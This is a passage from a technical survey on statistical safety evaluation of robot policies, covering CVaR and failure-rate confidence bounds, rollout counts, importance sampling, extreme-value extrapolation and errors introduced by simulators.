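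$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, there is no cost level x at which the observed share of rollouts costing at most x exceeds the true share by more than ε. The worst distribution consistent with this margin has a share ε of rollouts at the largest possible cost, M. The bound is the CVaR of that distribution:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,M+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon} .$$

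The last term is the average of the worst α − ε fraction of observed costs. If ε is as large as α, the imagined rollouts at M fill the whole tail and the bound equals M, which the evaluator knew before the test. The minimum test size is therefore the number of rollouts needed to bring ε below α.

The table gives our calculations from these formulas at 95% confidence.

| Tail mass α | Minimum rollouts for the VaR bound | Minimum rollouts for the CVaR bound |
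|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 14,979 |

With 100 rollouts, ε is 0.122, so this method cannot give a useful CVaR bound at α = 0.1. Halving α roughly doubles the minimum number of rollouts for VaR but quadruples it for CVaR.

Even 150 rollouts are only technically enough. If M is 1,000 and every observed cost is zero, the bound after 150 rollouts is 999, only 1 below M, and after 1,000 it is still 387.

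Setting α to 1 gives the bound for the mean, which has a similar weakness. After 100 rollouts without any cost, the bound guarantees only that the mean is below 122, which isn't enough to show that it is within a budget of 25.

Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on simulated running and swimming robots. They calculated each bound from 100 rollouts, repeated this 1,000 times with fresh rollouts, and compared the results with an estimate from 10,000 rollouts. All the bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. The bounds for VaR and the failure probability were quite tight, while those for the mean and CVaR were somewhat loose.

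The experiment used lenient settings, with 80% confidence and a tail made up of the worst 30% of rollouts. With these settings, the CVaR bound needs only nine rollouts to improve on M. The experiment confirms that the bounds are valid, but it does not show that 100 rollouts are enough for a bound at 95% confidence on the worst 10%.

### Why the largest possible cost matters

The CVaR bound needs M because a test can miss a rare but very large cost. If one rollout in 10,000 costs X and the others cost nothing, a test of 100 rollouts misses the costly case 99% of the time, yet CVaR at α = 0.1 is X/1,000, which can be arbitrarily large if X is unbounded.

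The maximum of a summed step cost is the number of steps times the largest possible step cost. Contact force has no such natural maximum, and peaks in published simulations reach several thousand newtons.

An evaluator can instead clip costs at a chosen ceiling, which makes the bound much tighter, but the guarantee covers only the clipped cost. With a ceiling of 100, a rollout that costs 1,000 counts as 100, so clipping may remove the harm that the evaluator wanted CVaR to capture.

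Another option is to assume that very high costs become rare quickly enough. Kolla and colleagues assume that tails shrink at least as fast as an exponential, but their CVaR result limits the chance that an estimate is too high, while a safety evaluator worries more that it is too low. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) covers errors in both directions. It also handles heavier tails by leaving out any cost above a ceiling that rises slowly as rollouts accumulate. To set the ceiling, the evaluator needs to know an upper bound on the average of some power of the cost, such as its square.

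These results describe how quickly errors shrink as the number of rollouts grows. They are less useful for planning a test because their constants depend on the unknown cost distribution. A sample of 100 rollouts can't show how the tail behaves at one in 10,000, so where the task's length sets a maximum cost, relying on that maximum is safer than making an assumption about the tail.

### A spotless record

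The general CVaR bound is particularly wasteful when a policy has no violations. Suppose that M = 1,000, d = 25 and α = 0.1, and that every observed cost is zero. The bound is then ε × 1,000/0.1, which is no greater than d only if ε is at most 0.0025. We calculate that this takes about 240,000 rollouts.

Another method, which bounds CVaR using the probability p that an episode incurs any cost, needs about 1,200 rollouts. If M is the maximum episodic cost and α is the tail fraction, the mean cost is at most pM, so CVaR is at most pM/α. The policy is tail-safe if p is at most 0.0025, and 1,197 rollouts without a cost establish that bound on p with 95% confidence.

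Both calculations use the same data and the same maximum, but the second needs only 1/200 as many rollouts. This is because the uncertainty about the probability of an event that never occurred shrinks as 3/n, while the margin ε shrinks only as 1.22/√n. The margin has to hold at every cost level at once, including levels in the middle of the distribution that don't matter here. On hardware, at a minute per rollout, 1,200 rollouts take 20 hours and 240,000 take more than five months.

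A few violations don't ruin this approach. If one rollout has a cost, the number needed rises to about 1,900, and with two it is about 2,500. When small costs are common, the evaluator can choose a limit s in advance and use

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\ \le\ s+\frac{(M-s)\,\Pr(C>s)}{\alpha},$$

which follows from the same minimisation formula. With s = 10, a policy that never costs more than 10 in a test can prove that it is tail-safe with about 2,000 rollouts. Choosing s after seeing the costs would invalidate the bound.

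### Passing a test takes more than the minimum

This kind of bound protects against approving an unsafe policy, but a test can also reject a safe one. Vincent and colleagues show both in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. A control sequence counted as safe if it had at least a 70% chance of keeping the robot's body within a set height range for the whole rollout. They tested 20 control sequences with ten rollouts each and repeated every test 1,000 times. The tests accepted unsafe sequences no more than 20% of the time, as intended.

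With ten rollouts, a sequence passes only if it fails at most one of them. By our calculation, a sequence that meets the requirement 90% of the time, well above the 70% threshold, would still be rejected in 26% of tests.

The smallest possible tests are even stricter. To show that at most 10% of rollouts exceed a limit, a test of 29 rollouts must have none over the limit, while a test of 100 may have up to four.

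| True exceedance rate | Chance of passing with 29 rollouts | Chance of passing with 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 23% | 44% |
| 2% | 56% | 95% |
| 1% | 75% | almost 100% |

A policy with a true rate of 5%, half the permitted level, would fail the shorter test about three times in four. The length of the test should therefore depend on the rate the developer expects as well as the permitted rate.

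Evaluators may also be tempted to repeat a failed test, which raises the chance of a false pass. If an evaluator keeps running fresh sets of 29 rollouts until one has no failures, a policy that fails exactly 10% of the time has a 38% chance of passing within ten attempts. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) advise evaluators to write down the number of rollouts and the rule for starting conditions before they begin. They also warn against changes during the test, such as fading light at sunset, because the rollouts then no longer come from the same distribution.

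The same work bounds the entire distribution of performance, so an evaluator can read off any quantile without choosing it in advance. The evaluator can also specify how far a bound may be from the true value on average, and the method finds the fewest rollouts that achieve this. This is a better basis for planning than confidence alone, because a bound that always equals M is certain to hold but gives no information about the policy.

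### Choosing the best of several policies

Developers often test several policies and keep the one with the lowest bound. This makes the bound less reliable, because a low bound may partly reflect lucky rollouts. Vincent and colleagues consider 100 identical policies, each tested separately. Choosing between them can't reduce the true cost, but the lowest of the 100 bounds will probably be too low.

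If each bound holds with probability 1 − δ, the bound for the chosen policy holds with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵐ, where m is the number of candidates. For ten candidates at 95%, that is about 60%. Confidence drops this far when the policies are equally good. If their costs don't overlap, chance can't affect which policy is chosen, and confidence stays at 95%.

The correction is to calculate every bound with a smaller error rate,

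$$\bar\delta = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}.$$

For ten policies and an overall confidence of 95%, each bound needs a confidence of 99.5%. By our calculation, the minimum number of rollouts per policy at α = 0.1 rises from 29 to 51 for VaR and from 150 to 264 for CVaR. If all the policies run on the same evaluation seeds, their results are no longer independent, and the evaluator should use δ/m instead, which makes almost no difference here.

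Testing the winner again with fresh rollouts also solves the problem, provided the evaluator reports only the second result. This often takes fewer rollouts, because only one policy needs the long test. The correction matters just as much when the candidates are checkpoints from one training run, and papers do not always mention that they selected among checkpoints.

If the aim is only to find the policy with the lowest CVaR, testing every policy equally wastes rollouts on poor candidates. Prashanth and colleagues adapt a method that drops the policy with the highest estimated CVaR after each round. With four policies and a total of 1,000 rollouts, it drops one policy after 158 rollouts of each, drops another once the remaining three have had 210 each, and stops when the last two have had 315 each. The chance of choosing wrongly shrinks exponentially with the total number of rollouts, but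 slowly if two policies have similar CVaRs. Their proof assumes continuous costs, so it does not strictly apply to violation counts.

### Stopping a comparison early

When two policies differ greatly, a fixed number of rollouts may be more than the comparison needs. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of rollouts and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

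The method resembles a bet. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and, for each pair of rollouts, bets some share ξ of it that the new policy will score higher than the old one. With scores r₁ and r₀ between 0 and 1, the stake changes as follows:

$$X \leftarrow X\,\big(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big).$$

The share ξ may depend on earlier results but not on the current pair. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator who declares the new policy better when the stake reaches 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%, no matter how often they check.

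Snyder and colleagues applied this to stored results from a large study of two-armed manipulation. On five simulated tasks, the fixed plan used 2,000 rollouts. Their method used 598 when it scored partial progress, while the best method that scored only success or failure used 1,280. On five hardware tasks, their method used 286 rollouts instead of 500. In each group, it had still not reached a decision on one task when the rollouts ran out.

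These comparisons concern average scores, not tails. An evaluator could use the method on mean cost by dividing each cost by the maximum cost, but the differences then become very small. If one policy always costs 20 and another always costs 10, with a maximum of 1,000, each pair can multiply the stake by at most 1.01. A decision therefore takes at least 302 pairs, even though neither policy's cost ever varies.

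Comparing exceedance rates is also slow when both are low. For rates of 10% and 5%, we calculate that the comparison takes about 330 pairs of rollouts, even if the evaluator knows the best share to bet from the start. Early stopping saves a lot of testing when policies differ greatly in task performance, but less when both are fairly safe.

### Customary numbers of rollouts

Most robot evaluations use far fewer rollouts per task than these calculations require. Snyder and colleagues put the usual range for manipulation at 10 to 60. In Abuelsamen's survey of methods for robot hands, 39 papers report the number of real-robot trials per task or condition. The median is 15 and the most common number is 10. Another 19 papers with real-robot experiments do not report a number.

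Recent papers fall within much the same range. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) run ten episodes for each of the 120 simulated tasks in *RoboLab*, and *HandsOn* also uses ten. On real robots, *RealDexUMI* (2026) runs 20 trials per task, *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) runs 30, and *HiFun* (2026) runs 50, plus 20 with deliberate disturbances. Abuelsamen reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 on hardware and 200 in simulation, and notes that the team set these numbers without deriving them.

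The trial counts in these studies were chosen to measure success, not safety cost, and the smaller counts give imprecise estimates even of success. Yang and colleagues estimate that ten episodes leave a margin of about 30 percentage points around a success rate near 50%. In the study with 30 trials, a gear-assembly success rate of 83% has an interval from 66% to 93%. Abuelsamen calculates that getting the margin down to 10 points takes about 100 trials, and that distinguishing two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points takes 57 matched pairs.

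The next table shows what the customary numbers could support if evaluators used them for safety. All figures are our calculations at 95% confidence.

| Rollouts | Rollouts in the worst tenth | Highest violation rate consistent with no violations | Smallest tail mass with a useful CVaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 2 | 14% | 27% |
| 30 | 3 | 9.5% | 22% |
| 50 | 5 | 5.8% | 17% |
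| 100 | 10 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 200 | 20 | 1.5% | 8.7% |

Ten rollouts without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of one in four. Thirty is the smallest number of rollouts in the table at which the largest observed cost is an upper bound on the 90% quantile. Two hundred rollouts allow only a very weak CVaR bound at α = 0.1, which cannot be lower than 865 when the maximum cost is 1,000.

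An evaluator cannot enlarge the sample by counting time steps instead of rollouts. Fifty rollouts of 1,000 steps each contain 50,000 step costs, but a robot that is pressing against a wall at one step will probably still be pressing against it at the next. Similarly, *RealDexUMI* does not average a task's subgoals as if they were separate trials, because later subgoals depend on earlier ones.

Small tails are also sensitive to faults in the test. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) excludes five of its 200 simulated scenarios because, for every policy, they register success within about 0.3 seconds, before the policy has done anything. Including them would add only 2.5 percentage points to a success rate. But if a similar fault produced high costs, the five rollouts would make up a quarter of the worst tenth. Evaluators need to set the rule for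 excluding such cases before they see the costs, or they could remove genuine high-cost rollouts along with the faulty ones.

Large benchmarks run enough rollouts in total to support some useful claims about a mixture of tasks. *RoboLab* runs ten episodes on each of 120 tasks, or 1,200 rollouts, and its software records gripper collisions and dropped objects. If a policy completed all 1,200 without a violation, its average violation rate across the tasks would be below 0.25% with 95% confidence. For any single task, with only ten rollouts, the upper limit would still be 26%.

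## Measuring rare failures with fewer rollouts

Plain sampling measures rare failures slowly because nearly every rollout ends without a failure. *Self-Evolving Learning for Embodied AI with Criticality Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot that fails by falling, getting stuck or hitting something with its body or thighs. It fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts, or about one in 2,800. With plain sampling, estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 failures, and so about 280,000 rollouts.

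Searching for failures is faster, but it doesn't show how often they happen. To estimate that frequency, an evaluator can sample dangerous conditions more often and correct for the oversampling, extrapolate from rollouts with moderate episodic cost to rarer ones, or use simulated rollouts in place of real ones.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous starts more common in the test than in use, then gives each one less weight. The steps are:

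1. Write down the probability P(s) of each starting condition s in use.
2. Choose test probabilities q(s) that favour dangerous starts but leave no possible start at zero.
3. Draw N starts from q, run the policy from each, and give each rollout the weight W = P(s)/q(s).
4. Add up the weights of the failed rollouts and divide by N.

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{rollout } i \text{ fails}]$$

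A start that is 50 times as common in the test as in use gets a weight of 1/50. With this weighting, the estimate is correct on average for any valid choice of q, and the choice affects only how much the estimate varies.

Suppose that a glass is near the edge of the table in 1% of a robot's starts in deployment, and that the robot breaks the glass in 40% of these and never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.4%, so 100 plain rollouts will probably contain no failure. The evaluator instead puts a glass near the edge in half of the test rollouts. Each of these gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the others each get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 20 of the 50 rollouts with a glass fail, the estimate is 20 × 0.02/100 = 0.4%. By our calculation, its standard error is a fifth of the failure rate, and plain sampling would need about 6,200 rollouts to match that.

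This saving depends on knowing which starts are dangerous. Suppose the robot also fails in one in 1,000 of the starts without a glass, for an unforeseen reason. The true rate is then about 0.5%. This failure does not appear in about 95% of tests, and their estimates average 0.4%. In the other 5%, a single such failure adds 2 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is usually too low and occasionally far too high. The problem comes from large weights on failures in starts where the evaluator expected none, since safe rollouts add nothing to the sum whatever their weight.

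### The Go2 test

He and colleagues use a small neural network, which they call a criticality model, to predict where the danger is. They train it on the outcomes of earlier rollouts. At each step of a Go2 rollout, the model scores 10,000 possible bumps and dips in the ground by how likely the robot is to fail there. The simulator then draws one of them with probability

$$q(s) = 0.99\,\frac{\text{score}(s)}{\text{sum of all scores}} + \frac{0.01}{10{,}000}.$$

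The second term keeps every bump possible, including those the model predicts will be harmless. Each rollout's weight is the product of P/q over all its steps. The estimated failure rate of 0.0358% comes from about 120,000 weighted rollouts. It applies to a robot that meets every kind of bump equally often, because the designers set P that way. To estimate a failure rate for pavements, they would need to know how common each kind of bump is there.

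One version of the paper's supplement says that the method reduces the number of rollouts by orders of magnitude, but neither the supplement nor the paper gives a measurement. A comparison with a retrained policy gives a rough idea of the reduction. In the 120,000 weighted rollouts, the original policy failed at least 681 times, whereas the same number of plain rollouts would contain about 43 failures. That is at least 16 times as many failures, but the reduction in rollouts could be much smaller if a few of the failures account for most of the total weight.

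That is a real risk when weights multiply. With the formula above, the ratio at a single step can reach 100, so two steps at that ratio can give a rollout a weight of 10,000 if its other ratios are near 1. One failure with that weight would add 8 percentage points to the estimated rate, more than 200 times the rate itself.

In tests with a simulated arm, He and colleagues stop steering a rollout once its running weight falls below 0.01. This avoids spending effort on rollouts that contribute little, but it does not cap large weights.

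They also used the method on a real arm that puts a banana on a plate. There the test chooses only the starting positions, so each trial has a single ratio, which cannot exceed 10. The 50 trials have an effective sample size of 12.44, calculated from the weights as

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

For a quantity unrelated to the weights, 50 such trials are about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. They can be more informative about failures if the large weights fall mostly on safe trials. One retrained policy had an estimated failure rate of 6.05%, with a 95% interval from 1.83% to 11.93%. Three failures in 50 plain trials would give an exact interval from about 1% to 17%, so the gain in precision was probably modest.

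Training the failure predictor also takes trials. For the banana task, He and colleagues used 99 labelled trials, about twice as many as the test itself contained. This can be worthwhile if developers reuse the predictor for many tests or, as here, for collecting training data. For a single test of one policy, an evaluator might do better to run all 149 trials without the predictor.

### Weights in a CVaR estimate

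To estimate CVaR from weighted rollouts, the evaluator sorts them from the highest cost down and adds up W/N until the total reaches α. The estimate is the weighted average of those costs, with only part of the last rollout counted if necessary. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same result:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \min_{s\ge 0}\;\Big\{\, s+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i\max(C_i-s,\,0)\Big\}.$$

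In the glass example, suppose a broken glass costs 100 and every other rollout costs 10. The 20 failures have a combined weight of 0.4%, so rollouts that cost 10 make up the other 9.6 percentage points of the worst 10%. CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore (0.004 × 100 + 0.096 × 10)/0.1 = 13.6. An evaluator who forgot the weights would average the ten costliest rollouts and report 100.

If the ordinary costs varied, the weighted estimate could be noisier than a plain one. Each rollout without a glass has a weight of 1.98%, so about five of them would make up most of the worst tenth, whereas a plain test of the same size would average ten rollouts over that tenth. A test designed to find catastrophes can therefore make the estimate of CVaR at a moderate α less precise. To estimate CVaR, the evaluator should favour starts whose costs are likely to be well above VaR, which may include many that are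 only moderately dangerous. The evaluator also needs different confidence bounds, because the usual ones for VaR and failure rates assume that every rollout has equal weight.

The method in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* samples single steps instead of complete rollouts, so it needs a simulator that the evaluator can reset to any state. After a short pilot, it estimates how much the uncertainty about each state and action affects the final CVaR, and takes more samples where the effect is larger. In CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete rollouts with the same number of simulated steps.

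The pilot can miss a rare disaster, and the method may then allocate too little to the state that causes it. A more cautious version therefore bases half the allocation on how often the policy visits each state. Both versions need a finite list of states, so they do not apply directly to a policy that acts on camera images.

### Extrapolating from the costs above a threshold

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate quantiles that lie beyond the largest observed cost. For many distributions, the amount by which a cost exceeds a threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution once u is high enough:

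$$\Pr(C-u\le x \mid C>u)\;\approx\;1-\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ determines how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ determines how quickly very high costs become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no maximum. If ξ is zero, the excesses follow an exponential distribution. If ξ is negative, costs cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

The evaluator chooses u, fits ξ and σ to the N_u costs above it, usually by maximum likelihood, and reads off the quantile for a small tail mass α:

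$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha \approx u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\Big(\frac{n\alpha}{N_u}\Big)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

When ξ is below 1, the corresponding CVaR is (VaR + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 rollouts have an episodic cost above 40 and the fitted scale is 20. The table gives the extrapolated quantiles for three values of the shape parameter.

| Shape ξ | Cost exceeded in 1 rollout in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
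|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 164 | 256 |
| 0.2 | 159 | 287 | 811 |
| 0.4 | 229 | 591 | 3,779 |

With only 50 costs above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.17, so the data can hardly distinguish one row from the next. Refitting the scale for each value of ξ would narrow the differences somewhat, but the one-in-10,000 figure would still depend largely on ξ, which the test estimates very imprecisely.

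The largest figure in the table is also impossible if a rollout has 1,000 steps that each cost at most 1, since the total can't exceed 1,000. A negative shape parameter allows for a maximum, but a smooth curve still can't fit a group of rollouts that all cost exactly 1,000, as they do when a robot stays wedged against a wall the whole time.

A similar problem arises when a robot can fail in several ways. Suppose a robot often scrapes furniture, at costs between 40 and 150, and in one rollout in 5,000 gets stuck in a corner at a cost of 900. A test of 1,000 rollouts has an 82% chance of including no corner failures. The curve is then fitted only to the scrapes, and extrapolating from it gives no information about the corner failures. Tetteh and Fleming found separate groups of low and high costs for one of their running robots, so the concern is realistic.

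*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the Pareto fit during training to keep a high quantile of cost, not just the mean, within budget. The paper reports fewer violations during training than with the methods it compares, and shows an example in which the Pareto curve matches the tail of the costs better than a Gaussian. A rough estimate of the tail may be good enough to guide training, but two of the paper's choices would be questionable in a safety test.

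They set the threshold at the mean cost. This leaves plenty of data above the threshold, but it is low for a theorem about very high thresholds. They also reuse data from earlier versions of the policy by multiplying each cost by an importance weight. This works for estimating a mean, but in a tail fit it turns a cost of 50 with a weight of 2 into a cost of 100 that never occurred.

Where simulation is fast, evaluators can check how well extrapolation works on their task. They could fit the curve to 1,000 rollouts, predict the cost that one rollout in 10,000 exceeds, and compare the prediction with the costs in 100,000 further rollouts. A good match would support using the method on similar policies, but not on a policy that fails in a new way.

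### When the simulator understates the tail

All these methods reduce the error from running too few rollouts. They don't correct a simulator that makes dangerous events too rare. Vincent and colleagues extend their upper confidence bounds to cover a limited amount of this error. Let η be the most by which the real exceedance rate can be above the simulated one, at any cost limit:

$$F_{\text{sim}}(x)-F_{\text{real}}(x)\le\eta\quad\text{for every } x .$$

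For VaR, the evaluator subtracts η from the tail mass and uses the ordinary bound. The evaluator adds η to the margin of error ε for CVaR and to the upper bound for a failure rate. The table lists the minimum number of rollouts at α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, which we calculated from these formulas.

| Possible shift η | Minimum rollouts for VaR | Minimum rollouts for CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 150 |
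| 0.02 | 36 | 235 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.08 | 149 | 3,745 |
| 0.1 | no bound | no bound |

At a shift of 0.1, the simulator might be missing the entire worst tenth of real rollouts, so no number of simulated rollouts can bound the cost of that tenth. If the shift η is 0.05 and the largest possible cost is 1,000, half of the rollouts in the worst tenth could still cost 1,000 each, so the CVaR bound can't fall below 500, no matter how many simulated rollouts have zero cost. To prove that CVaR is within a budget of 25, η would have to be below 0.0025.

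If an evaluator ignores the shift, the guaranteed confidence can be far below the stated confidence. With 100 rollouts, the fifth-largest cost bounds the 90% quantile with 95% confidence if the simulator is exact. With a shift of 0.05, the guaranteed confidence falls to 56%. With the same shift and 1,000 rollouts, it falls almost to zero, because the bound is so close to the simulated quantile that it leaves no margin for the shift.

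Vincent and colleagues tested the adjusted failure bound by changing how much a simulated four-legged robot's starting state varied. The bound kept its stated confidence whenever the shift was within the allowance. They acknowledge that the allowance may be difficult to choose. Measuring it with real rollouts would not help much, because the margin of error for comparing the two distributions falls below 0.1 only after 150 real rollouts. With that many, the evaluator could apply the CVaR bound to the real rollouts directly.

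The problem is worse for very rare failures. If the Go2's real failure rate were only 0.1 percentage points above the simulated one, it would be almost four times as high. Importance sampling can estimate the simulated rate very precisely without detecting this difference.

### Failures that the simulator causes

A simulator can also exaggerate the tail. Zhou and colleagues examined LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video along with the robot's actions, on the 50 two-armed tasks of RoboTwin. Of the model's 190 failures, 52 contained a contact artifact, meaning a sudden movement that neither gravity nor the robot's touch explains.

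Forty of the 52 came from five tasks with thin-walled containers such as baskets, where the policy failed only 44 times in total. In one rollout, the robot released a can inside a basket and the can shot out at 22 metres per second. The physics engine had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket wall, and it pushed the two apart in a single step. The calculated overlap in such cases is typically about 2 centimetres.

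An artifact doesn't prove that the simulator alone caused the failure. Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 failed rollouts with the same robot commands but limited how fast the engine could separate the objects, and 21 succeeded. Ten of the 19 successful rollouts with an artifact failed when replayed, some presumably because the can had originally bounced back into the basket.

The study measured task success, not safety cost, but simulation artifacts could distort a tail measure far more than a success rate. They occurred in 80 of 2,060 rollouts, or about 4%. If each were scored as a thrown object with a high cost, they would make up 39% of the worst tenth of rollouts and could fill the worst hundredth. A failure predictor trained on such data would shift sampling towards thin-walled baskets, and importance sampling would then give a precise estimate of the physics engine's failure rate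 instead of the policy's.

Other simulator errors could hide danger. In another benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found objects that stuck to an open gripper. A glass that should have fallen might therefore stay in the air and add nothing to the episode's cost.

Deleting every suspicious rollout is risky because some are genuine failures. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the rollouts that the detector flagged contained a real artifact. Repairing the engine and rerunning the test is better. After the repair, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts on the five container tasks, compared with 89 before, and none contained an artifact. The frequency of artifacts depends on the engine. In two benchmarks that use MuJoCo, a different engine, artifacts occurred in only 7 of 700 rollouts and were much slower.

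### Joining real and simulated rollouts

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run n trials both on the robot and in a matching simulation, and N more in simulation only. If Y is a real score and f the simulated score for the same conditions, the estimate of the real mean is

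$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{paired}}(Y_i-f_i).$$

For example, if the simulated scores average 0.70 and the real scores in the paired trials average 0.05 lower than their simulated counterparts, the estimate is 0.65. The correction removes the simulator's average error. The method's confidence interval is valid for any number of trials if the scores have known upper and lower limits.

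The number of hardware trials saved depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. Badithela and colleagues took a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with many other objects. They used 60 objects tested both on hardware and in simulation, and 700 simulated ones. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Combining real and simulated results gave an interval 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone, and they report that the method saved more than 25% of the hardware trials.

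The method saved more than 20% with a second policy, where the correlation was 0.59, but saved nothing when the correlation was about zero. Extra simulation eventually stops helping because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the 60 paired differences.

Badithela and colleagues use the method only to estimate a mean, but the statistical technique behind it, prediction-powered inference, can also give confidence intervals for quantiles, and so for VaR. The method applies directly to an exceedance rate, because that rate is a mean. It can also bound CVaR through Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. If s is chosen in advance, the expectation in the formula is a mean too, and the method can estimate it if the largest possible cost is known.

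None of these extensions would save real trials when failures are rare, however. Suppose 60 paired trials contain no failure, real or simulated. The real trials alone show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 4.9%. The joined estimate could improve on this only with a tighter limit on how often the robot fails when the simulator predicts success. But 60 pairs without such a failure give the same 4.9% limit, and more simulated rollouts cannot lower it.

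A simulator may be more useful for choosing which real trials to run. An evaluator can use it to find starts that look dangerous, test those more often on the robot, and weight the real results by importance sampling. An inaccurate simulator makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every start can still be chosen and the evaluator knows how often each one occurs in use. In the glass example, 100 real trials chosen this way would contain about 20 failures. But only half of the trials would test starts without a glass, so the evaluator would be less likely than in a plain test to see a failure that the simulator had not predicted.
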